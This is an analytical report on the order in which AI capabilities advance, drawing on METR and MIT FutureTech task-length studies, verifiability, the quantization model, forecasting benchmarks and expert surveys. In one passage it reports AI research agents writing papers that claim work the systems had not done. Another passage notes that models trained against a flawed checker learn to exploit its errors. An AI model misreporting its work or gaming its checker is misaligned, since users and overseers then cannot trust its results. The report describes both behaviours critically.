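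Moravec was right that machines would prove difficult theorems before they could cook or clean. He was less accurate about social interaction, which he placed among the last abilities machines would master. Chatbots could hold a fluent conversation by the time of GPT-3.5, before AI could do competition mathematics, which belongs with the abilities he expected sooner. Conversation in text is only part of social interaction, but it is a large part.

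Moravec's dates for robots were much too early. In 1991, he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought some of them would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he wrote that his 1988 near-term forecasts had succeeded with one big exception, the absence of household robots.

This failure also casts doubt on the claim about computation. Moravec thought the first general-purpose robots would need a billion operations per second. By his own figures, the computing power available to AI programs was half of that in 1998 and doubling every year. The robots didn't arrive on time even though the computing power did. Either his estimate was far too low, or robots needed something besides faster hardware, such as better ways to learn from experience.

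### When does human working time predict failure?

The time a task takes people is a more precise measure of difficulty than effort or evolutionary age, and researchers can use it to compare tasks within one field. METR's curve is valid only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. So when METR compared nine benchmarks in 2025, it checked how much success depended on task length. It set aside any benchmark where, for most models, doubling the length divided the odds of success by less than 1.28.

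The relationship between working time and AI success was strong in competitive programming. METR suspects this is partly because longer problems there are also harder in other ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, length seemed to matter a lot for the older GPT-4 Turbo but little for Gemini 2.5 Pro. As models approached the maximum score, they did nearly as well on the longest questions as on the shortest. So working time can predict which questions AI answers correctly first and then stop being useful for predicting the few that remain.

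Questions about videos barely followed the pattern. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Long videos might contain a lot of irrelevant footage, so METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much of each video a viewer needs to answer the question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, and the data were consistent with no effect.

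METR's explanation is that a longer video doesn't require more steps, because the number of moments a question refers to doesn't grow with the video's length. This fits the idea that length matters when each extra step is another chance to fail. However, the result doesn't fairly test whether human working time predicts success, because a person can skip ahead in a video. METR found no data on how long people take to answer these questions, and says those times might predict success better than video length.

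Price was no better a predictor. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 model wasn't significantly correlated with what the client paid. This surprised METR because the jobs seem to need skills close to those in benchmarks where working time does predict success, and METR offers no explanation. A forecaster therefore can't assume that AI will master cheap jobs before expensive ones, even within programming.

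### Thousands of ordinary work tasks

The largest test of working time so far is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the research group MIT FutureTech. Its tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. This avoids some of the selection that Narayanan complains about, because AI researchers didn't pick the tasks for being interesting.

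The study worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 screened 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time.
2. GPT-5 turned each task into short, realistic cases of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information and needed only a written answer.
3. Five models out of a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each case in at most 700 words.
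4. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation judged whether the case was realistic, estimated how long it would take a person, and rated each answer from 1 to 9. The researchers didn't tell them that AI had written the answers.

A score of 7 means a manager would accept the answer without edits. After strict quality checks, the study had 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 cases, based on 6,648 tasks. Averaged over all models, 60% of answers were at least acceptable, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better than an average worker's.

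Longer tasks were only slightly harder. The fitted curve was

log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀(minutes).

This gives a success rate of 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task. Near the average, making a task ten times longer lowers the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points.

Mertens and colleagues also fitted their curve to METR's data and found a slope of −1.08, four times as steep. The table shows what the two slopes imply for a model that succeeds 60% of the time on tasks of some starting length. The last column gives a form of concordance, the chance that a model can do the shorter of two tasks when one is ten times as long as the other and the model can do exactly one of them.

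| Data | Ten times longer | 100 times longer | Chance that the model can do the shorter task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech | 53% | 47% | 57% |
| METR | 34% | 15% | 75% |

How long a task takes people is a useful guide to which task AI will manage first in METR's data, but in the MIT data even a tenfold difference in length predicts the order only a little better than chance.

In what Mertens and colleagues call a "crashing wave", the curve is steep, and models quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", the curve is flat, and success rises gradually at every length. Frontier models improved by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and their success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% in mid-2024 to above 70% by the third quarter of 2025. If that pace continued, they would succeed at 88% to 97% of the tasks by 2030.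 The researchers regard this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

The time horizon in these data doubled every 2.7 months, which sounds faster than most of METR's estimates. The researchers warn against giving this much weight, because when the curve is almost flat, the horizon can double repeatedly while models learn to do very few additional tasks.

Newer models gained about equally on short and long tasks, with slopes of −0.27 for frontier models from 2023 and 2024 and −0.28 for those from 2025. But the advantage of larger models over smaller ones shrank as tasks got longer. The researchers suggest that long tasks may need extra training in how to combine steps, which size alone doesn't provide.

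### Law, repair and other kinds of work

Success rates and slopes both differed between families of occupations:

| Job family | Success rate | Average length (hours) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 | No clear effect |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 3.8 | No clear effect |
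| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 | −0.39 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | No clear effect |

In about half of the 22 families, longer tasks were clearly harder for models. In the rest, the data showed no reliable effect, though some of those samples were small (legal work had only 600 ratings). Task length also explains little of the difference in model performance between families. Legal tasks took people half as long on average as computing tasks, yet models did worse on them, so a forecast that ranked fields by task length would have put these two in the wrong order.

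Newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most families, which supports Becker's suggestion that fields differ more in how well AI performs than in how fast it improves. If that continued, legal tasks would be among the last in this set to reach any given success rate.

### Why are METR's curves so much steeper?

Mertens and colleagues tested several explanations. METR's suite includes tasks that take people only seconds, and models almost always succeed at these, but the slope was still −0.99 without the shortest ones. Errors in workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the result, which is implausibly large. Combining strong and weak models could hide steep individual curves, but the curves for single models were mostly flat too.

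The researchers think the kind of task matters more. METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a definite solution, where one mistake can ruin the result. In their mathematical model, a task has a number of critical steps, and the slope depends on how quickly that number grows with the task's length. A program that takes ten times as long to write may have many more places where an error is fatal, while a longer report may only need more paragraphs, and a manager may accept it even if one of them is weak.

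The way people judged the answers may also have contributed. A program runs the code in METR's tasks, while the workers only read an answer, so they could miss an error that would cause trouble later. This seems more likely in a case that would take days to check properly. Each case also came with all the information it required. If real tasks are long largely because people have to gather that information, the models skipped the part that would have separated long tasks from short ones.

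The choice of tasks leaves out a great deal of work. GPT-4's screening removed 37% of the tasks in the catalogue, including mainly physical ones, and the remaining cases didn't involve opening files, using software or talking with someone over several turns. Removing the tasks that seemed least suited to language models narrows the range of difficulty, so progress may look more even than it would across the whole economy. For example, installation and repair got the top score, but that score covers written work such as describing a fault or planning a repair. A model that does this well may still be unable to replace the broken part.

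## Do checkable answers, training data and developer effort decide what advances first?

Working time and evolutionary age describe what a task is like for people, but an AI model learns tasks through training. So AI might advance first where a program can check its answers, where its training data contain many relevant examples, or where developers put in the most money and work.

### How training on checked answers works

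A verifiable task is one whose result someone can check cheaply and reliably, often with a program. Developers use such tasks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method behind much of the progress of reasoning models. It works like this:

1. The developer collects problems and a checker for each one, such as an answer key or a set of tests that a program must pass.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. Its choice of words is partly random, so the attempts differ.
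3. The checker scores every attempt, usually 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones.

In a common version, the weight that training gives to attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and r̄ is the average score of all attempts at the same problem. If two attempts out of eight succeed, r̄ is 0.25, so each success has a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

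The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts, but a model that solves it one time in 1,000 has only a 6% chance of doing so.

Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can check millions of answers by comparing them with a key or running the code. Suppose training needs a million scores. A program that takes one second per score can finish in 17 minutes on 1,000 computers. An expert who takes ten minutes per score would need more than 80 years of full-time work.

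The checker also has to be accurate. One that is wrong 40% of the time needs about 40 times as many verdicts as one that is wrong 10% of the time to tell good answers from bad ones. If a checker's errors follow a pattern, more verdicts don't help, because the model learns to produce whatever the checker wrongly rewards.

Expert judgment of research is slow and noisy. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

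### The verifiability prediction

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned this into a general prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, from about July 2025. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are much harder to check, such as inventing a diet, which takes a minute, while finding out whether it is good for most people would take years.

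Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is highly verifiable if it has five properties:

1. People agree on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A checker can handle many solutions at once.
4. The score closely tracks the quality of the solution.
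5. The score can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years, and to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, made a similar prediction. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) in November, he called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task, because it determines how much an AI model can practise. To practise, a model must be able to start again, make many attempts and get a reward for good ones. According to Dubach's summary of a 2026 talk, *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy thinks that AI will eventually be able to automate everything, and that verifiability mainly determines the order.

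Both statements came after the gains they seem to explain best. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and Wei's essay treats the success of reinforcement learning as an established fact. Neither statement can therefore count as a successful prediction of the speed-up in mathematics and programming that Epoch AI found with reasoning models.

Results since then fit the prediction but are a weak test of it. Models mastered the hardest tier of FrontierMath during 2026, but anyone who expected fast-improving fields to keep improving fast would have predicted that too. The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* recommends much the same rule for jobs, which is to watch where AI starts to improve rapidly.

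Verifiability also can't predict which of two equally checkable tasks will advance first. For example, a program can check answers to both short factual questions and chess puzzles, but models reached 90% on the factual questions first.

A fair test would rate many domains on the five properties before AI reaches expert standard in them, then check how closely the ratings match the order in which it does. Wei's essay doesn't include such ratings. Its main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But Wei notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. This leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with the easy-to-check ones.

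### Which skills do the training data teach first?

A language model learns a great deal by learning to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that this knowledge comes in separate pieces, called quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small procedure, and a model either has it or doesn't. In their account, well-trained models first learn the quanta that help most with prediction. In the simplest version of the theory, how much a quantum helps depends only on how often it is useful.

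If we number the quanta from most to least common, the chance that a random piece of text requires quantum k is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α sets how quickly the quanta become rarer and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. After a model has learned the first n quanta, its average loss is approximately

Lₙ = a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)),

where a is the loss on text for which the model has the right quantum and b is the loss on text for which it doesn't. Each new quantum appears suddenly, but average loss falls smoothly because there are so many of them.

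Take α = 1, which makes the constant 1.645, and suppose that a model needs 100 examples to learn a quantum:

| Quantum | Examples per million | Training examples needed to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 6,079 | 16,000 |
| 100th | 61 | 1.6 million |
| 200th | 15 | 6.6 million |

A million training examples are enough for a model to learn the first 77 quanta, and ten million are enough for the first 246. But a developer can change the order in which the model learns them by adding examples. If the 200th quantum is a step in legal reasoning, adding 90 suitable examples to the million raises its total from 15 to 105, and the model learns it before the 100th quantum.

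Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks, and used the formula to set how often each one appeared. Small networks learned each subtask suddenly, roughly in order from most to least common, while the average loss fell smoothly.

In a family of real language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, performance on most words improved at several model sizes instead of jumping at one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that predicting most words requires several quanta. The fitted α was 0.083. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, a model ten times as large learns ten times as many quanta, but its avoidable loss falls by only 17%. This is another reason why particular abilities are hard to infer from loss.

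Later theoretical work supports parts of the model and revises others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the assumed pattern of frequencies from more basic principles, but its results imply that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, not strictly one after another. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the model accurately predicts how loss falls as networks get larger, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls during training. It proposes a rival "Domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next. If so, the order would depend both on how common skills are and on which ones are prerequisites for others.

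*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about order. It tracks 91 tasks through the training of models from four families. The models first learned to copy a word, followed in rough order by simple operations on letters, finding facts in a passage, logic, and multi-step arithmetic. They mostly learned combined tasks, such as changing a verb's form and then capitalising it, after learning the component tasks.

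The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81. On average, two models learned roughly four out of five pairs of tasks in the same order. The orders were similar even though one model was trained mainly on code and another mainly on ordinary language, which suggests that the mix of training data isn't the only influence.

Liu and colleagues did not measure how often each skill was useful, so their results fit both the frequency and prerequisite explanations. The tasks were also very simple, the largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the study covered only the first stage of training. Quanta are also hard to use in forecasts, because researchers can identify them only after training, and what they find often doesn't correspond to a recognisable skill.

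Rare skills may be hard to teach without new data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model to the case where developers are running out of text, and assumes that training repeatedly on the same text adds no new rare skills. If that assumption is right, a developer who wants a model to do an uncommon kind of work well has to obtain more examples of that work.

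### What developers choose to work on

Developers have good reason to focus on skills that customers will pay for. To improve those skills, they buy data, hire experts to write and grade examples, and build environments in which models can practise. Karpathy cites these choices, as well as verifiability, to explain which skills advance first. In the talk that Dubach summarises, he says models excel at what developers put into reinforcement learning and struggle with whatever falls outside the training data.

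Karpathy's example is chess, at which OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program could check chess moves equally well before and after the improvement, so if he is right that the difference came from what OpenAI put into the training data, verifiability can't explain the timing. But this is only one example, and he bases it on his memory of a commercial product, not on an experiment.

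In coding, all three explanations point the same way. Tests can check programs, the internet contains a huge amount of code, and customers pay for coding agents. AI companies are themselves heavy users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that median daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers reached $2,400 in October 2026. Fast progress in coding therefore can't show which explanation matters most, but two other kinds of work could:

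| What decides the order | Coding | Checkable but neglected work | Open-ended but heavily funded work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Early | Early | Late |
| Training data | Early | Early if examples are common | Early if examples are common |
| Developer effort | Early | Late | Early |

Models do badly on some tasks that seem to be checkable but neglected by developers. Reading an analog clock has a single right answer, yet the best model in Stanford's 2026 AI Index read the time correctly only about half the time. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* reports that the best systems scored 33% on questions about Earth observation.

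R&D World also describes a user who asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it after a few seconds, and got a time of 10 minutes and 12 seconds. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the voice model had no tool for starting a timer and that a fix might take another year. Elapsed time is easy to check, but the model couldn't measure it because OpenAI had not yet given it a timer.

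These cases favour the effort explanation, but developers rarely publish how much training they devote to a skill, and inferring neglect from poor performance would make the argument circular. The cases do show that forecasters can't use verifiability alone to predict which skills will advance first. They don't refute Wei's law, which is about how easy it is to train AI on a task, not whether developers do so.

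Spending money can also make a task easier to check. Wei points out that an answer key or a good set of tests takes work to prepare but makes every later check easy. The start-up Taste Labs is trying something similar for visual design. According to Newmoney's *Thais Castello Branco*, it has raised $18.5 million, pays about 1,000 creative professionals to rate designs, and works with leading AI developers. It breaks a web page or presentation into measurable parts, such as typography, colour and proportion. If this works, spending will have made design more verifiable, and it will be hard to tell there too whether verifiability or effort explains the progress.

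### Open-ended research

AI research is probably the best example of open-ended work with heavy funding, since leading AI companies openly aim to automate it. Kirgis and colleagues tested how well agents do this research by giving each of the main research questions from two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

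The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed some promising directions but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, so lack of feedback wasn't the main problem. The AI reviewers never accepted a draft, and they made many of the criticisms that the human reviewers later made, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A checker can identify a bad paper without making it clearer how to write a good one.

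Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But a second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

A larger test had similar results with newer models. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions set by the scientists who supplied the problems. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, found breaches of research integrity in 114 of them, most often claims about work that the system had not done. GPT-6 Astra itself wrote 11 papers without such breaches, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that open-ended work is improving too. However, GPT-6 Astra was judging its own papers, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts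 on quality only about two-thirds of the time.

Models also do badly at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and people agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. At that level of agreement, even careful experts would often give a model conflicting rewards, which makes this skill hard to train.

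### Is the gap widening?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite rapid progress on verifiable tasks and the two rejected papers, which come from a study that Kapoor and Narayanan helped run. This is good evidence of a gap, but the study's result comes from one date, so it can't show that the gap is growing.

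Whether the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks is growing can also depend on how it is measured. Suppose AI can do verifiable tasks of eight hours and open-ended tasks of one hour, and both lengths double every four months. A year later, it can do verifiable tasks of 64 hours and open-ended tasks of eight. The difference has grown from seven hours to 56, but the verifiable tasks are still eight times as long, and open-ended work is still one year behind.

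Naam also argues that a gap is growing between benchmark-based forecasts and real work inside AI companies, but real work differs from benchmarks in many ways besides being harder to check. OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks don't follow checkability closely. TechRadar reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, even though infrastructure is mostly software that a program can test. The communication tasks may have been easier, or people may have judged them less strictly.

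*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best measurement of how fast research judgment is improving. The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a model. To separate judgment from programming skill, the model being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the model's result is compared with the best expert's.

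The main result is a compute multiplier, which is 2 if the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of frontier models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that.

The same models' final scores, relative to the expert's, improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months without speeding up. Both results can be true because the last improvements in a run take a lot of computing time. Suppose the expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that reaches 0.9 in 40 hours has a multiplier of 0.5, and one that reaches 1.0 in 40 hours has a multiplier of 1. The second model's multiplier is twice the first's, but its score is only 11% higher.

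TasteVal measures judgment, but on problems that Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made easy to check. They also tried hiding the scoring method on four of the problems, so that models had to work out for themselves whether they were making progress:

| Model | Multiplier with scores | Multiplier without scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the scores roughly halved the multiplier for the newer model, Opus 5.0, a loss equivalent to about three months of progress at the recent rate. The older model, Opus 4.5, lost slightly more. If the gap between checkable and less checkable work were widening, the newer model should have lost more. Four problems are too few to settle this, and neither drop was statistically significant. Opus 5.0 also seemed better at making its own checks. It often built test sets from public data that resembled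 what it expected the hidden test to contain, while Opus 4.5 mostly reused its training data as a check, which often predicted the hidden score poorly.

Even without scores, these problems were less open-ended than those in Kirgis's study, because someone had already chosen the question and a hidden score existed. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can pick problems worth solving. A model that labelled 540 of the final solutions found no truly new component in any of them or in the human experts' solutions, so the benchmark may not require invention.

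Other less checkable work is improving too. Workers' ratings of AI answers to ordinary office tasks rose steadily, and METR's graders saw AI improve at designing tests of AI. Open-ended work is clearly behind, but there is little evidence that the time lag is growing.

### Forecasting, where the answers come late

Forecasting world events has only some of Wei's five properties. Everyone can eventually agree on what happened, but the outcome may not be known for months. A single outcome is also a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, since an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. On a strict reading of the verifiability prediction, forecasting should therefore lag behind mathematics and code.

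AI forecasting did lag, but not for long. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. On questions from May to August 2026, they led by 0.26 points, a statistical tie, as Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* and the Hindustan Times.

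The wait for outcomes may matter less than it seems, because developers can train a model on past questions whose outcomes are already known. If the events happened after the model's training data end, the answers aren't in that data, and a program can score thousands of forecasts immediately. Those questions would then serve the same purpose as Wei's answer key.

Progress in prediction can still be slow when answers can be checked quickly. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 AI experiments whose results were already available. Models have improved only gradually since GPT-4 Turbo. They have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of simply guessing that the next score will equal the last one and the estimated limit that chance places on accuracy. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

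## Have expert forecasters got the order of milestones right?

Forecasts written years in advance are a better test of whether anyone can foresee the order of milestones than Wei's rule about checkable tasks, which came too late to show this. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when AI will reach specific milestones, such as winning a mathematics contest or folding laundry as well as a shop worker.

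A set of dated forecasts can be wrong about the pace of progress or the order of milestones. If the milestone that forecasters expected last comes early, while one they expected soon still hasn't happened, they got the order wrong, and assuming faster or slower progress overall wouldn't correct the forecasts.

### How survey answers become dates

AI Impacts invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round. The Hungarian news article Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the years in which they saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people:

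| Survey | Respondents | Year of 50% chance for every task |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December of that year but published them only in September 2026.

The last column is a forecast of overall progress. The surveys also ask when single tasks will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, describe how the answers become a date:

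1. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Some respondents name the years by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Others get fixed years, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and give a probability for each.
2. The researchers fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, so that it gives a probability for every year.
3. They average everyone's curves, year by year.
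4. The year in which the average reaches 50% is the survey's median date.

Averaging the forecasts can make the median date depend on a few respondents. Suppose half the respondents are sure a task will be feasible within ten years, and half are sure it will take more than forty. The average chance rises to 50% by year 10 and stays there for thirty years. A few extra pessimists would move the median date from year 10 to after year 40, putting the task much later in the predicted order. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the curve fitting and the averaging require judgment.

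The wording of the question also affects forecasts. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), people asked to name years expected AI to do every task in 17 years, while people asked for probabilities by fixed years expected it in 34. Nobody knows which wording gives better forecasts, so the researchers give them equal weight. The wording can also change the order of milestones, because its effect varies between them. Levermore (2023) compared the two wordings for ten of the 2016 milestones and found that fixed years gave later forecasts for five, the same forecast for three and earlier ones for two.

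### The 2016 forecasts after six and a half years

In February 2023, Levermore judged which of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey AI had publicly reached. He counted 10, though he thought the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15 because some judgments were subjective. The survey counted a milestone as "feasible" if a laboratory could reach it within a year of work, so he used the experts' probabilities for five and a half years after the survey.

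He graded the forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 to the total if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and random probabilities score about 0.33. Levermore also changed the forecasts in several ways to see whether they would have done better:

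| Version of the forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As the experts gave them | 0.21 |
| Every date 1.2 times as far away | 0.25 |
| Every date 1.5 times as far away | 0.26 or 0.27 (the post gives both) |
| Every date 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| Every date 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

Stretching or shrinking all the dates tests whether the experts got the pace right, and shuffling them tests whether they got the order right. Both changes made the score worse, so Levermore concluded that the experts deserve slightly more trust about how fast AI would progress and which areas would progress fastest.

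The gap between 0.21 and 0.31 overstates the evidence about order, because 0.31 comes from a single random shuffle. Under the scoring rule Levermore describes, the average over all shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine does at least as well as the real forecasts. A forecaster with no opinion about order could also have nearly matched the experts. Levermore estimates that the experts expected about nine of the 32 milestones by then, and giving every milestone that same 28% chance would have scored 0.22.

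His rule is a little harsh on the experts because it rounds nearly every forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, so a milestone they considered 45% likely counts as 10%. We can avoid this problem by using the median dates instead of the probabilities.

Pairing each of the ten reached milestones with each of the 22 unreached ones gives 220 pairs. The experts get one point for a pair if they gave the reached milestone the earlier date, and half a point for a tie. They score 134 of the 220 points, a concordance of 0.61. With lists this short, guessing would score at least 0.61 about one time in six.

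Ties account for part of the low score. The experts' median forecast was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 milestones, and their medians were tied in 58 of the 220 pairs. The experts ordered 105 of the other 162 pairs (65%) correctly.

Levermore used only the answers from people who named years. The dates in Grace and colleagues' paper combine answers to both wordings of the question and contain few ties. With those dates, the concordance is 0.67 (132 of 198 pairs). This excludes one milestone that was reached, grouping unfamiliar objects. So the 2016 experts probably did only somewhat better than chance up to 2023.

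Their mistakes followed a pattern. They thought that eight milestones had at least an even chance of being feasible in time, and AI reached four of them:

- winning at poker
- sorting very long lists
- answering simple factual questions
- grouping unfamiliar objects

AI had not mastered Angry Birds or StarCraft, learned Atari games from 20 minutes of play, or folded laundry at a shop worker's speed. But it had reached six milestones that the experts expected to take more than ten years, including writing simple Python programs and answering open-ended questions. According to Levermore, AI progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

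Some of these errors may reflect which tasks laboratories chose to work on. The survey asked what a laboratory could do if it tried, but Levermore could count only what laboratories had done and made public. If the best-funded laboratories lost interest in Angry Birds, its absence from the list doesn't show that the experts misjudged its difficulty. This explanation is less convincing for laundry, because robotics companies have kept working on it.

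### Mathematics overturns the list

The 2016 experts expected two mathematics milestones to come last. By Levermore's figures, they expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam, a difficult university contest, after 35 years and to prove theorems worthy of top journals after 50. AI had done neither by February 2023, and the experts earned 20 of their 134 points for this.

AI then improved quickly at mathematics. In 2025, models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, but none solved its hardest problem. The forum post *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad in July 2026.

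Research problems followed within weeks. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute chose in 2000 as the most important unsolved questions in mathematics. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports that thousands of AI agents worked on it in parallel for 88 hours. In October, OpenAI released findings on 377 more problems in fields from number theory to topology, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*.

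On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, another of the Millennium problems, is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

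These results change the score for the 2016 survey:

| Milestones counted as reached | Concordance, Levermore's dates | Concordance, Grace's dates |
|---|---|---|
| The ten from February 2023 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Those and theorems for top journals | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Those and the Putnam | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Both additions involve some judgment. The survey's milestone requires AI that "routinely and autonomously" proves such theorems and thinks of them itself. The 377 findings satisfy "routinely", but people posed famous problems like Navier-Stokes, and Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis until near the end. A strict judge might say that AI hasn't fully reached this milestone. The Putnam milestone is less doubtful, since models that get perfect Olympiad scores and settle famous conjectures can very probably match the best students.

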